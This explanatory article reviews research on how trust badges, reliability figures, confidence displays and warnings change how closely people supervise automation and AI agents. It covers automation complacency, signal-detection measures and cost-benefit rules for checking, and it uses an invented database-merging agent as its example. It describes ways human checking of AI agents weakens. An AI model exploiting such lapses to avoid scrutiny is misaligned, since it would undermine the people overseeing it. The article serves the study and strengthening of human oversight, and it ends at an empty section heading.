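# How displaying an agent's trust or certification status changes human vigilance

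## What is a status display, and how is vigilance measured?

A status display is anything an interface shows about a machine's standing, as distinct from the machine's output. Examples include safety certificates, "verified" badges, reliability figures, live confidence scores and names such as "autopilot". Pilots, drivers and online shoppers have long seen such displays, which now also appear beside AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with tools and data on a person's behalf. Designers add them to help people decide how much to rely on a machine, but a reassuring display may also lead people to check too little. Vigilance is the attention and checking a supervisor gives to a machine, and it shows in what the supervisor inspects and which errors they catch.

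Suppose an AI agent that maintains a company's customer database asks an employee for permission to merge 400 pairs of duplicate records and delete the leftovers. The prompt shows the request, an approve button, a reject button and a blue tick with the words "Verified agent". A few of the pairs are different customers who share a name, which the employee could discover by opening some of the records. The tick doesn't help the employee spot these errors, because the agent received it before making this request.

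Badges of this sort are already in use. *Verified Agents in Rovo* (2026) introduces one for agents in Rovo, the AI product of the workplace software company Atlassian. An administrator at the customer's organisation grants the badge by selecting "Verify agent" from a menu. The badge is "a trust signal only" and does not change the agent's permissions. Atlassian's help page for administrators, *What’s a verified Rovo agent?*, states that the status identifies an agent as "safe, accurate, and supported", but Atlassian does not require the agent to pass a test first.

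The employee's job has two parts, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) calls monitoring and intervention. Monitoring means searching for cues that something is wrong or risky, and intervention means stopping, overriding or changing what the system does. Here the employee looks for cues in the customer records and intervenes with the reject button. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), the EU's data protection authority, calls oversight effective when it has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes". An employee who reads the prompt carefully but still approves the bad merges does not meet that standard.

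### Five kinds of status display

The same prompt could carry any of five displays.

| Kind | Example in the prompt | Who issues it | What the issuer claims | Does it change from case to case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification mark | "Verified agent" | An outside body or an administrator | Somebody has checked the system against a standard | No |
| Reliability disclosure | "96% of past merges were correct" | The developer, the operator or an evaluator | How often the machine is right overall | No, apart from occasional updates |
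| Confidence display | "Match probability: 62%" | The machine, by a method its developer chose | How likely this particular output is to be right | Yes |
| Autonomy indicator | "Autopilot: on" | The developer, sometimes under a regulator's rules | How much the machine does without a person | Only when the mode changes |
| Warning | "12 pairs have different birth dates" | An automatic check | Something in this case needs attention | Yes |

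The last column matters most for supervision. The employee can use a mark or figure that stays the same for every request to judge how much checking the agent needs on average, but not to choose which of the 400 pairs to open. She can use a confidence display or a warning to choose, provided it differs between good and bad merges.

Actual products blur these distinctions. Cronian and Johnson (2026) drafted a standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain under which verification providers give each agent a risk score from 0 to 100. The score makes the result of a certification look like a measurement, and only the holder of the agent's wallet receives the detailed findings.

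Warnings also lead people to take the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Automatic checks failed visibly for some of the faults and passed for others. Although the instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality, one participant recalled of the test cases and the check that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

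### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is the supervisor's attitude towards the machine, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is whether the supervisor accepts, checks or overrules the machine's output. The two are only loosely correlated. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between people's questionnaire scores and how often they followed the AI's advice was 0.425, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

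Trust can therefore change while vigilance stays the same. Suppose the badge raises the employee's trust rating from 3.5 to 4.2 out of 5, but she still opens the records behind 20 of every 100 requests. A researcher who collected only the ratings would wrongly conclude that the badge changed how closely she supervises the agent. Vigilance can also fall without trust rising. After hundreds of prompts, she may stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue.

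Reliance can also rise on both correct and incorrect outputs. For example, a reviewer might receive ten requests, eight sound and two faulty. Without the badge, she approves six of the sound requests and one of the faulty ones, so she decides seven cases correctly. With the badge, she approves all ten, which raises her accuracy to eight out of ten even though she no longer catches either faulty request.

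*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern in an experiment on explanations that accompany AI advice. Explanations raised the share of cases that people handled appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode incorrect advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect of explanations on whether people followed the advice also did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. The paper warns against treating the gain as evidence that people got better at telling good advice from bad.

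Two terms for failures of vigilance come from aviation and process control. Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice or missing a problem the machine did not flag. Automation complacency is checking a machine less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, so a person who checks less is not necessarily complacent.

Calibration is the match between how far people rely on a machine and how far it deserves it. A match on average is weak evidence of good reliance, because people can still accept wrong suggestions and reject right ones. One common test, which *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists among others, counts reliance as excessive when people accept a system's suggestions more often than the system is right. A person who accepts two of three suggestions, when two are right, passes this test. All three of her decisions are correct if she rejected the wrong suggestion,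 but only one is correct if she rejected a right one. More generally, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that when AI accuracy and reliance are both 66.7%, joint accuracy can lie anywhere between 33.3% and 100%.

Researchers therefore score responses to right and wrong advice separately. They ask a person for an answer, show the AI's advice, and let the person revise. *Relative AI reliance* is measured in cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right, and is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer. *Relative self-reliance* is measured in cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong, and is the share in which the person kept the original answer. Someone who switches in eight of ten cases of the first kind and doesn't switch in four of ten of the second scores 0.8 and 0.4. She is good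 at accepting right advice but poor at resisting wrong advice, which wouldn't be visible in a single accuracy figure. Researchers exclude cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because they can't tell whether the advice had any influence.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used this answer-first procedure. The procedure is better suited to studying advice than to studying agents. The employee in the database case never writes her own list of duplicates before the agent proposes one, so a study of her vigilance has to measure what she inspects, approves and stops.

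### How researchers measure vigilance

Questionnaires are the easiest way to measure vigilance, but the coding experiment shows that they can mislead badly. In 43 cases where participants missed a fault that had passed the automatic checks, they also rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement. In 34 of those cases (79%), the rating was 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked worked better, with ratings averaging 4.14 for faults caught and 3.49 for faults missed. But these ratings were informative mainly when compared with the same person's usual rating, since a person who habitually gave high ratings did not necessarily check more than one who gave low ones.

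The share of outputs a supervisor inspects is a closer measure of vigilance, but a supervisor can open an output without examining it. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of 71 tasks with a hidden fault, but fixed the fault in only 28. In a billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose the fault, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not. Counting tests would give both the same score. The time participants spent was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they recognised the fault and 5.8 when they missed it, though part of that gap may be the time needed to repair the fault.

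Eye movements show where a supervisor looks, which is useful when the evidence is in a known place, such as one dial among several. They are a weaker measure of whether the person has understood what is there. Across all participants in the coding study, tasks with a caught fault had fewer fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) per minute, but the 16 people who caught one fault and missed another made more fixations per minute in the task where they caught it. *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* (2026) used a subtler method, estimating how students divided their attention between two images from their judgements of which event came first. A wrong label did not draw extra attention to its image.

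The most direct measure of vigilance is how many errors people catch. Researchers must know which outputs are wrong, so they usually plant the errors themselves, and the result depends on what they plant and when. Participants in the coding study fixed 8% of the hidden faults in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest. They fixed 12 of 24 when the fault came straight after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though the second figure comes from only six people.

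In driving and flight, where a failure starts at a clear moment, researchers can also time how long the supervisor takes to respond. A slow response suggests that the supervisor's attention was elsewhere. This measure works poorly for approval prompts, because a bad request looks like any other and an employee who misses it never reacts to the problem.

### Sensitivity and response bias

A supervisor can catch more errors by objecting to everything, so signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, considers two rates together. The hit rate H is the share of errors the supervisor stops, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of correct outputs the supervisor stops. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied the theory to people who oversee AI.

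From the two rates come two quantities, where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve:

- Sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), is how well the supervisor tells errors from correct outputs. At zero she does no better than chance.
- Response bias, c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)], is her readiness to object. A higher c means that she needs stronger evidence before she stops anything.

If people catch all the planted errors or none, z becomes infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends the usual correction of adding one half to each count.

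Here are invented results for 1,000 requests, 100 of them faulty.

| Interface | Faulty requests stopped (of 100) | Sound requests stopped (of 900) | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 60 | 180 | 780 | 1.1 | 0.29 |
| Badge on every request | 43 | 90 | 853 | 1.1 | 0.73 |
| Warning on suspect requests | 71 | 117 | 854 | 1.7 | 0.29 |

The badge and the warning produce almost the same number of correct decisions, but only the warning makes the employee better at telling faulty requests from sound ones. With the warning, she stops more faulty requests and fewer sound ones than she did with no display, and a change in her readiness to object could not have achieved both. With the badge, she makes fewer mistakes of one kind and more of the other. A badge could also lower her sensitivity if it led her to stop opening records, because she would lose the evidence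 she used to judge requests.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured such a shift in 290 people who judged whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, while three other groups received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, but all three groups with AI recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence than the people who worked alone. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but the same bias as everyone else. The experiment shows that AI advice can move the threshold unnoticed. It does not show how advice affects error-catching, because a "hit" meant spotting a theme, not catching the AI in a mistake.

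A shift in bias can still be an improvement if the supervisor had been objecting too often or too rarely. The best threshold is a likelihood ratio, β*, and she should object when the evidence is at least β* times as probable if the request is faulty as it is if the request is sound.

β* = (share sound ÷ share faulty) × (what is at stake in a sound request ÷ what is at stake in a faulty one)

The stakes are the value of deciding correctly plus the loss from deciding wrongly. With 900 sound requests and 100 faulty ones, the first term is 9. If a faulty request has three times as much at stake as a sound one, β* is 3, and the employee should object only on fairly strong evidence. If it has thirty times as much at stake, β* is 0.3, and she should object even when the evidence slightly favours the request being sound. In the table, the badge prevents 90 needless stops but lets 17 more faulty requests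 through, so it is worthwhile only if a faulty request has less than about five times as much at stake as a sound one. That may be true of a merge the company can undo, but probably not of a permanent deletion.

Information about the agent also changes the calculation. If a certification mark correctly identifies agents that err in 1% of requests instead of 10%, the first term rises from 9 to 99, and the employee is right to object much less often. Where a display varies from case to case, the threshold should vary with it. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) derives the best policy for a person helped by an automatic detector, which is to use a lower threshold when the detector raises an alert and a higher one when it does not. An employee who follows this policy objects more readily to the pairs with different birth dates than to the rest. Over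 all 400 pairs, these shifts in bias improve the combined discrimination of the employee and the display.

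## Why do people check reliable machines less, and when is that a mistake?

An employee who learns that an agent errs in 1% of its requests instead of 10% has good reason to check fewer of them. But people also stop checking for reasons that have little to do with a machine's error rate, such as having other work to do or believing that someone else has already checked. Psychologists have measured these effects since the early 1990s, at first in simulated cockpits.

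### Steady machines and busy operators

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave 40 people a computer flight simulation. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants had to catch themselves. For some people, the routine's reliability (the share of malfunctions it detected) stayed either low or high through four 30-minute sessions. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed than people whose routine varied.

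High reliability alone can't easily explain that gap, because the steady condition included a poor routine as well as a good one. The people who did better had a routine whose reliability kept changing, which may have reminded them that it could fail. The effect also depended on whether people had other tasks. When watching the systems was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability changed.

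Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed results like these in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. In the flight simulation, a participant who neglected the steering would have seen the consequences within seconds, whereas neglecting the automated task usually had no consequences. Participants therefore shifted their attention to the steering, which did no harm until the automated routine missed something.

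Removing the other tasks may not solve the problem for long. Sharpe (2025) argues in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for humans. If so, the good results from half-hour sessions with only one task may not carry over to someone who reads approval prompts all day.

A later experiment casts doubt on whether people adjust their checking to reliability at all. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 participants monitored three automated displays at once, which were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. Eye tracking showed that participants spread their attention roughly equally across all three, rather than looking most at the least reliable one. Their success at detecting failures barely varied with reliability, but it fell when the workload was high. The paper concludes that people who monitor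 several displays trust or distrust the system as a whole by default. An employee who supervises both a reliable agent and an unreliable one might likewise check them equally, although nobody in this experiment was supervising agents.

Very rare failures are hard to catch even for people who are trying. Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, asked 73 people to monitor three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two mistakes. When it missed a target, 34% of participants noticed, and when it raised a false alarm, 67% did. The imbalance was similar in the 2019 experiment, where participants failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. This is probably because a false alarm puts something on the screen to examine, while a miss leaves the screen unchanged.

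Foroughi and colleagues also asked participants about trust, which fell among those who detected the failures and rose among those who did not. A missed error looks like a success, so people who check poorly can come to believe that they don't need to check more carefully.

Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, give a formal model of how people learn from such experience. The model stores each encounter with a machine as a situation, a choice and an outcome. The strength of a memory is

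A = log(Σ tⱼ^−k) + noise,

where tⱼ is the time since the jth occasion on which the person had or recalled that experience, and k sets how fast memories fade. The person's expectation is a blend of remembered outcomes in which stronger and more relevant memories count for more. She relies on the machine when that expectation beats the alternatives. If k is 0.5, a failure from 100 minutes ago adds a tenth as much to the sum as one from a minute ago.

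The model fitted data from a search task in which people chose between an automated cue that appeared at once but was right only 70% of the time and a human commander's cue that was always right but took five seconds. The model's estimate of the automation's reliability was close to people's own ratings. If the model also applies to supervision, a failure affects later checking only if the supervisor notices it, and the effect fades unless she encounters another.

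### Checking behind another checker

A certification mark implies that someone has already examined the machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, studied a similar belief in a factory task. Students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Some worked alone. Others believed that an industrial robot arm called Panda had inspected each board first, and they saw red squares around the defects it had supposedly found. The researchers had faked the inspection and placed the squares themselves. The squares marked every defect in the first three quarters of the session, but left five of 24 unmarked in the last quarter.

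Each image started out blurred, and the students sharpened a small square at a time by moving the mouse over it, so the program could record how much of each board they looked at and for how long. Students who followed the robot and students who worked alone both uncovered around 90% of the average board, and both sped up from about 19 seconds per image to about 11. Both groups also reported high effort and said they felt responsible for the result. Yet the students who followed the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five unmarked defects, compared with 4.2 for those who worked alone.

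This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only 42 people. The reported p-value of 0.029 fits a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same statistic would give about 0.07. Practice may also explain part of the gap, because the students who worked alone had spent three blocks finding defects themselves, while those who worked with the robot had not yet had any unmarked defects to find.

Cymek and colleagues suggest that the robot's partners looked without taking in what was in front of them, and other research has found the same thing. They recount that participants in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) opened information that would have exposed an error, missed the error anyway, and did not know afterwards what the information had been. In a cockpit study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, most pilots scanned the display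 that shows the active flight mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation. Similarly, the employee in the database case could open as many records as she did before seeing the badge, yet catch fewer bad merges.

People can also check less when their partner is human. Cymek and Manzey earlier studied pairs of people who inspected chemical products one after the other. When the second person saw that the first made almost no mistakes, the second checked less often over time and missed more defects than people who worked alone.

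In both experiments, the second inspector had more information than a badge would give. The robot's partners saw marks on particular boards, and they had seen the robot's marks turn out to be right 72 times. An employee who sees "Verified agent" for the first time has only the belief that somebody once checked the agent. These experiments do not show whether that belief alone would make her less attentive.

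### Letting trainees meet failures

Telling people that a machine can fail does much less to make them check it than letting them see it fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students to run a spacecraft's simulated life-support system, and analysed the results of 23. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, identified the fault and proposed a repair. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, the aid raised no alarm for two of ten faults for half the students, and worked perfectly for the other half.

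In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. The second group had also requested information more often while the aid reported no problem, at 19.1 times a minute against 14.4. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second overlooked it. The first group had apparently learned from one missed alarm during the test what the second had learned in training.

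The lesson did not carry over to other kinds of failure. On the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but named the wrong cause, and 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, with no real difference between the groups. On earlier faults, the students who caught the mistake had looked at 89% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 49% for those who followed the wrong advice. Even so, a fifth of those who followed the wrong advice had first looked at every reading that could have proved it wrong.

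Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by their laboratory that used the opposite training, in which trainees encountered wrong diagnoses. The trainees later verified diagnoses more carefully but did not check the system more when the aid reported nothing. Training for the database employee would therefore need to include missed duplicates as well as bad merges, because someone who has seen the agent combine two different customers may still not search for duplicates it failed to list.

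The students took the test straight after training, so the experiment can't show how long the benefit lasts. Two other studies suggest that repeated exposure would help. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed and whether the failure was their first or second. They found that failures influenced people more than the time spent working with the aid. In *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000), Farrell and Lewandowsky built a simple neural network that learns from experience. It reproduced both the basic complacency effect and the effect of handing control back to the operator from time to time.

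### Four weeks with a car that steers itself

Drivers show the same change outside the laboratory. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, lent people a Volvo S90 for four weeks and recorded what they did while driving. The car's Pilot Assist system controls its speed, distance from the car ahead and position in the lane, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* reports the first trial, in which ten volunteers became more likely to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone the longer they used the system. When they used adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance but does not steer, they were no more disengaged than when driving manually.

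Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, applied the same analysis to 29 drivers in three groups. In the second fortnight, drivers were more likely to be distracted or drive hands-free with Pilot Assist than when they drove manually. Two of the groups had become more distracted since the first fortnight. The third was highly distracted from the start, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest this was because these drivers spent much of their time on roads where the system performs well. In the model of Lebiere and colleagues, a quick run of successes would also have that effect.

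The trial's strength is that it followed real driving over weeks. But it staged no failures, so it measured where drivers' eyes and hands were, not how many problems they would have missed. It also did not vary what drivers were told about the car, and the system's name may have affected their behavior. A rise in distraction also does not show how much attention would have been enough.

### When is checking less the right choice?

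A missed failure is weak evidence that an operator was complacent, and this problem affects the whole literature on complacency. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised it in 2000, in a passage that the aviation safety firm Aerossurance reproduces in *Complacency: A Useful Concept in Safety Investigations?*. "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator," they wrote, when the fault may lie in the design of the system. A person with several instruments to watch can't look at all of them at once, so even if she divides her attention in the best possible way, an instrument will sometimes fail while she is looking at another. Researchers therefore have to compare what she inspected with what an ideal supervisor would have inspected.

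Bahner and colleagues followed part of this proposal by counting the readings a student needed to verify each diagnosis. But their measure treats skipping any of those readings as complacency, no matter how long checking takes or how often the aid has been right.

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation and calculated which had the lowest. When they applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, they found that people with steady, highly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently, which supports the usual account. But these people became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less so. Surprisingly, the model also implied that the best way to divide attention did not depend on how reliable the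 automation was.

A simple rule shows how both that result and the objection of Moray and Inagaki can be right. Four quantities determine whether a check is worthwhile:

- p is the probability that the output is wrong.
- d is the probability that a check catches the error if there is one.
- L is the loss that catching the error prevents.
- c is the cost of the check, including the work the supervisor could have done instead and any sound outputs she stops by mistake.

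A check prevents an average loss of p × d × L, so the supervisor should check when

p × d × L > c, or equivalently when p > c ÷ (d × L).

Suppose checking a request costs the database employee 2 dollars of her time, a check catches 80% of errors, and an uncaught error costs the company 500 dollars. She should check an agent's requests if its error rate is above 2 ÷ (0.8 × 500), or 0.5%, which is one error in 200 requests.

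| Agent | True error rate | Average loss a check prevents | Cost of the check | Net value of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No badge | 2% | $8.00 | $2.00 | +$6.00 |
| Badge that means 1% | 1% | $4.00 | $2.00 | +$2.00 |
| Badge that means 0.4% | 0.4% | $1.60 | $2.00 | −$0.40 |

She should check the unmarked agent. If the badge reliably indicates an error rate of 0.4%, she is right to skip the check, not complacent. If it indicates 1%, the badged agent still has half the error rate of the unmarked one, but each check she skips loses the company 2 dollars on average. A badge can therefore correctly identify better agents and still lead her to check too little.

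The employee often won't know which of the two meanings the badge has, and she would need evidence about the badge itself to find out. Needless checking wastes 40 cents per request, but misplaced trust loses 2 dollars. If those two meanings are the only possibilities, she should skip checks only when she is more than 83% sure that the badge means p is 0.4%.

Under this rule, the ideal amount of checking can stay the same when reliability changes. With a threshold of 0.5%, an agent that errs in 10% of cases and one that errs in 40% should both be checked every time. A change in reliability affects the decision only if the error rate crosses the threshold. The stakes can matter more than reliability. If a wrong deletion would cost 50,000 dollars instead of 500, the threshold falls to 0.005%, and even the best agent in the table needs checking.

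Competing work raises c, the cost of a check, because checking takes time from other tasks. If a busy hour raises c to 10 dollars, the threshold becomes 2.5%, and the employee is right to let even the unmarked agent's requests through unchecked. The drop in checking under load in some experiments, which the attention account predicts, may therefore be a sensible response. It is a mistake if more is at stake in the neglected task than in the one that replaced it, and the remedy is then to give the employee less to do.

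Following another checker mainly lowers the detection rate, d. In the circuit-board experiment, students who worked alone found 85% of the five critical defects, while those who worked with a robot found 66%, although both groups spent the same time and effort. If the employee's detection rate fell by the same 19 percentage points, from 80% to 61%, each check on the unmarked agent would prevent an average loss of about $6.10 instead of $8.00. Checking would still be worthwhile, and she would still do it.

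People who check too little may have misjudged the risk, or they may have judged it correctly and accepted it. Gemma Innes-Jones, whose 2012 conference paper Aerossurance discusses, wanted investigators to draw this distinction instead of using the label "complacency". Better information about the machine helps someone whose estimate of p is wrong, but it won't help an employee who knows the error rate and bears none of the 500-dollar loss, because the 2 dollars of effort may outweigh everything else for her.

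### Why some random checks stay worthwhile

The rule treats p as known and fixed, but in practice supervisors often infer it from experience, and a short run of good outcomes proves little about rare errors. Aerossurance describes a 2015 near miss on a railway line near Doncaster. A team of track workers had walked back from their work site in the morning while trains were running, and nothing had happened. They assumed the walk would be safe again after lunch.

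The same reasoning would mislead the database employee. An agent that errs in 2% of requests has a 36% chance of getting 50 in a row right. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.5%, she would need to check about 600 requests without finding an error if her checks caught every error, or about 750 if they caught 80%.

Even a correct estimate can go out of date. The developer may replace the underlying model, or the company may start sending the agent a different kind of record. If the employee has stopped checking, she no longer collects the evidence she would need to notice the change. Some errors would become obvious without checking, but a wrongly merged customer record can go unnoticed for months.

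Suppose the agent with the 0.4% badge makes 2,000 requests a week. Checking a request loses 40 cents on average, so no request is worth checking on its own. If the error rate then jumps to 5% and nobody notices, each skipped check loses 0.05 × 0.8 × 500 − 2 = 18 dollars, or 36,000 dollars a week in total. If complaints take ten weeks to expose the problem, the loss reaches 360,000 dollars.

The employee could instead check a random 5% of requests, which is 100 a week, and go back to checking everything if she finds two or more errors in a week. While the agent is performing well, she finds an average of 0.32 errors a week and has about a 4% chance of a false alarm each week. The random checks lose 40 dollars a week, and occasional weeks of needless full checking add an average of about 30 more. After the jump, she finds an average of four errors a week and has a 91% chance of noticing the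 change in the first week. The company loses an average of about 37,000 dollars before she notices, about 320,000 less than it would without the checks. The policy's total cost is about 70 dollars a week, so it pays for itself even if such a jump happens only once in 80 years.

The sample has to be random. If the employee opens only the requests that look odd, she learns little about errors in the ones that look normal. If she always checks the first 20 each morning, she will miss a fault in a batch of records processed in the afternoon.

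Small changes take longer to detect. If the error rate rises from 0.4% to 1%, she has only a 19% chance of finding two errors in any week, so she would typically need about five weeks to notice. But each week of delay costs much less, about 4,000 dollars.

The calculation assumes that she still catches 80% of the errors in the requests she checks, which is optimistic for someone who sees one error every three weeks. In the near-perfect system that Foroughi and colleagues tested, only 34% of people noticed the miss. If she caught errors at that rate, her chance of noticing the jump to 5% in the first week would fall from 91% to 51%. The company could counter this by planting a few known errors among the requests she checks. The share she catches would provide an estimate of d, and finding them might keep her alert, as missed alarms in training did for the students Bahner and colleagues tested.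 Their results also suggest planting every kind of error that matters.

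## Does showing reliability or confidence improve supervision?

A reliability disclosure gives the database employee one error rate for all the agent's requests, while a confidence display can also show her which ones to open. How much that helps depends on how many of the errors are in requests marked low-confidence.

Suppose the agent gets 20 of 1,000 requests wrong. As before, a check costs 2 dollars and catches 80% of errors, and each uncaught error costs 500 dollars. If the employee knows only the overall error rate, she should check everything, which leaves the company 6,000 dollars better off than if she checked nothing. Now suppose a confidence display marks 100 requests as "low confidence", and 17 of the 20 errors are among them. If she checks only those 100, the company gains 6,600 dollars with a tenth of the work. But if only 8 of the errors are among the 100, checking only those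 gains just 3,000 dollars. She checks 90% less in both cases, so we can't tell from the amount of checking whether a display has helped.

### One figure for every case

Without a displayed reliability figure, people judge a machine by the mistakes they happen to see. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) reports three studies in which students searched slides of military terrain for a camouflaged soldier with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation also made students rely on the aid more when it was unreliable, so it raised their trust without helping them match that trust to the aid's reliability.

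A plain error count had a similar effect on opinions. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) describes an earlier experiment by Dzindolet's group in which people judged 200 such slides, and half the participants then learned how many errors the aid had made. That half rated the aid more favourably. Seeing individual errors had apparently given the others too low an opinion of it.

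Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) measured behaviour as well as opinions. Their 24 participants had to tell friends from enemies in a simulated combat task, using an aid that checked each soldier for an electronic tag. The aid's "friend" responses were always correct, but an "unknown" response could mean an enemy, a neutral or a friend without a working tag. The aid's reliability varied during the experiment, and the researchers told half the participants how reliable it was. Those participants adjusted their response bias to the aid's reliability more appropriately than the others did.

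A "more appropriate" response bias means a threshold closer to the best one for the circumstances. Suppose that 80% of "unknown" soldiers are enemies in one session and 60% in another, the rest are friends, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. In the first session, a participant should treat an "unknown" soldier as an enemy unless what she sees is at least 4 times as likely to come from a friend as from an enemy. In the second, that threshold drops to 1.5 times. Someone who doesn't know the percentages can make this adjustment only by trial and error. The result comes from only 12 people in each group.

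The kind of figure matters too. Du and colleagues give the example of an airport scanner that raises an alarm for 95% of real threats and stays silent for 95% of harmless bags. If 1% of bags contain a threat, the chance that an alarm is genuine is

(0.95 × 0.01) ÷ (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 16%.

An officer who hears that the scanner is "95% accurate" could easily believe that 95% of alarms are genuine. She needs to know that only 16% are, a figure statisticians call the positive predictive value. The 95% is the hit rate, the share of real threats that trigger an alarm, and she can use it only if she also knows how common threats are and can do the calculation.

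Du and colleagues tested the effect of showing a detector's reliability on 60 students, who steered a swarm of simulated drones while searching the drones' photographs for people. The imperfect detector helped with the search, but students had to leave the steering display to inspect the photographs themselves. Some students were told the detector's overall success rate or its predictive values, which are how often its alarms were correct and how often its silences were. They relied on the detector more appropriately and scored higher than students who were told how often it raised an alarm when a person was present and how often it stayed silent when no one was.

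The difference between hit rates and predictive values may explain some of the inconsistent findings on such displays. In an experiment by Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), people monitored a simulated aircraft system after learning that the automation's reliability was "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%", both of which were hit rates. They trusted the automation no more appropriately and performed no better than people in an earlier study who had not been told. The database employee can directly use a predictive value, such as "96% of past merges were correct". A hit rate, such as "The agent finds 96% of duplicates", sounds equally reassuring, but it doesn't show her how many of the proposed merges are wrong.

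### Confidence in the case at hand

The clearest comparison of overall reliability with case-by-case confidence information comes from a flight simulator study, *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006). Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches with a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft but was sometimes wrong. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

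The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The stalls are the strongest evidence because they measure what happened to the aircraft rather than what pilots thought of the aid. The reversals suggest that the display helped because pilots who knew the advice was doubtful had a reason to reconsider it when the aircraft didn't respond as expected. But the groups were small and consisted entirely of professional flight instructors. The display also showed how confidence had changed over time, so it is unclear whether pilots benefited from the current score, its history, or both.

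The design of the display can also affect how people use the information. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) used the combat task to compare four ways of showing how likely the aid's answer was to be right: as a pie chart or a random mesh, either integrated with the aid's answer or separate from it. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately, and told friends from enemies better, with the mesh than with the pie chart, and with the integrated display than with the separate one. A better threshold alone could not have produced this gain in sensitivity.

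Not every likelihood display has had this effect. Fletcher, Bartlett and colleagues (2017) asked people to find targets in simulated sonar returns, with rings that showed how likely each return was to be a target. The rings did not seem to improve people's overall ability to tell targets from noise. Even an accurate score only adds clutter unless it contains information the person lacks and she gives it the right weight.

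### Do people work less when the machine is confident?

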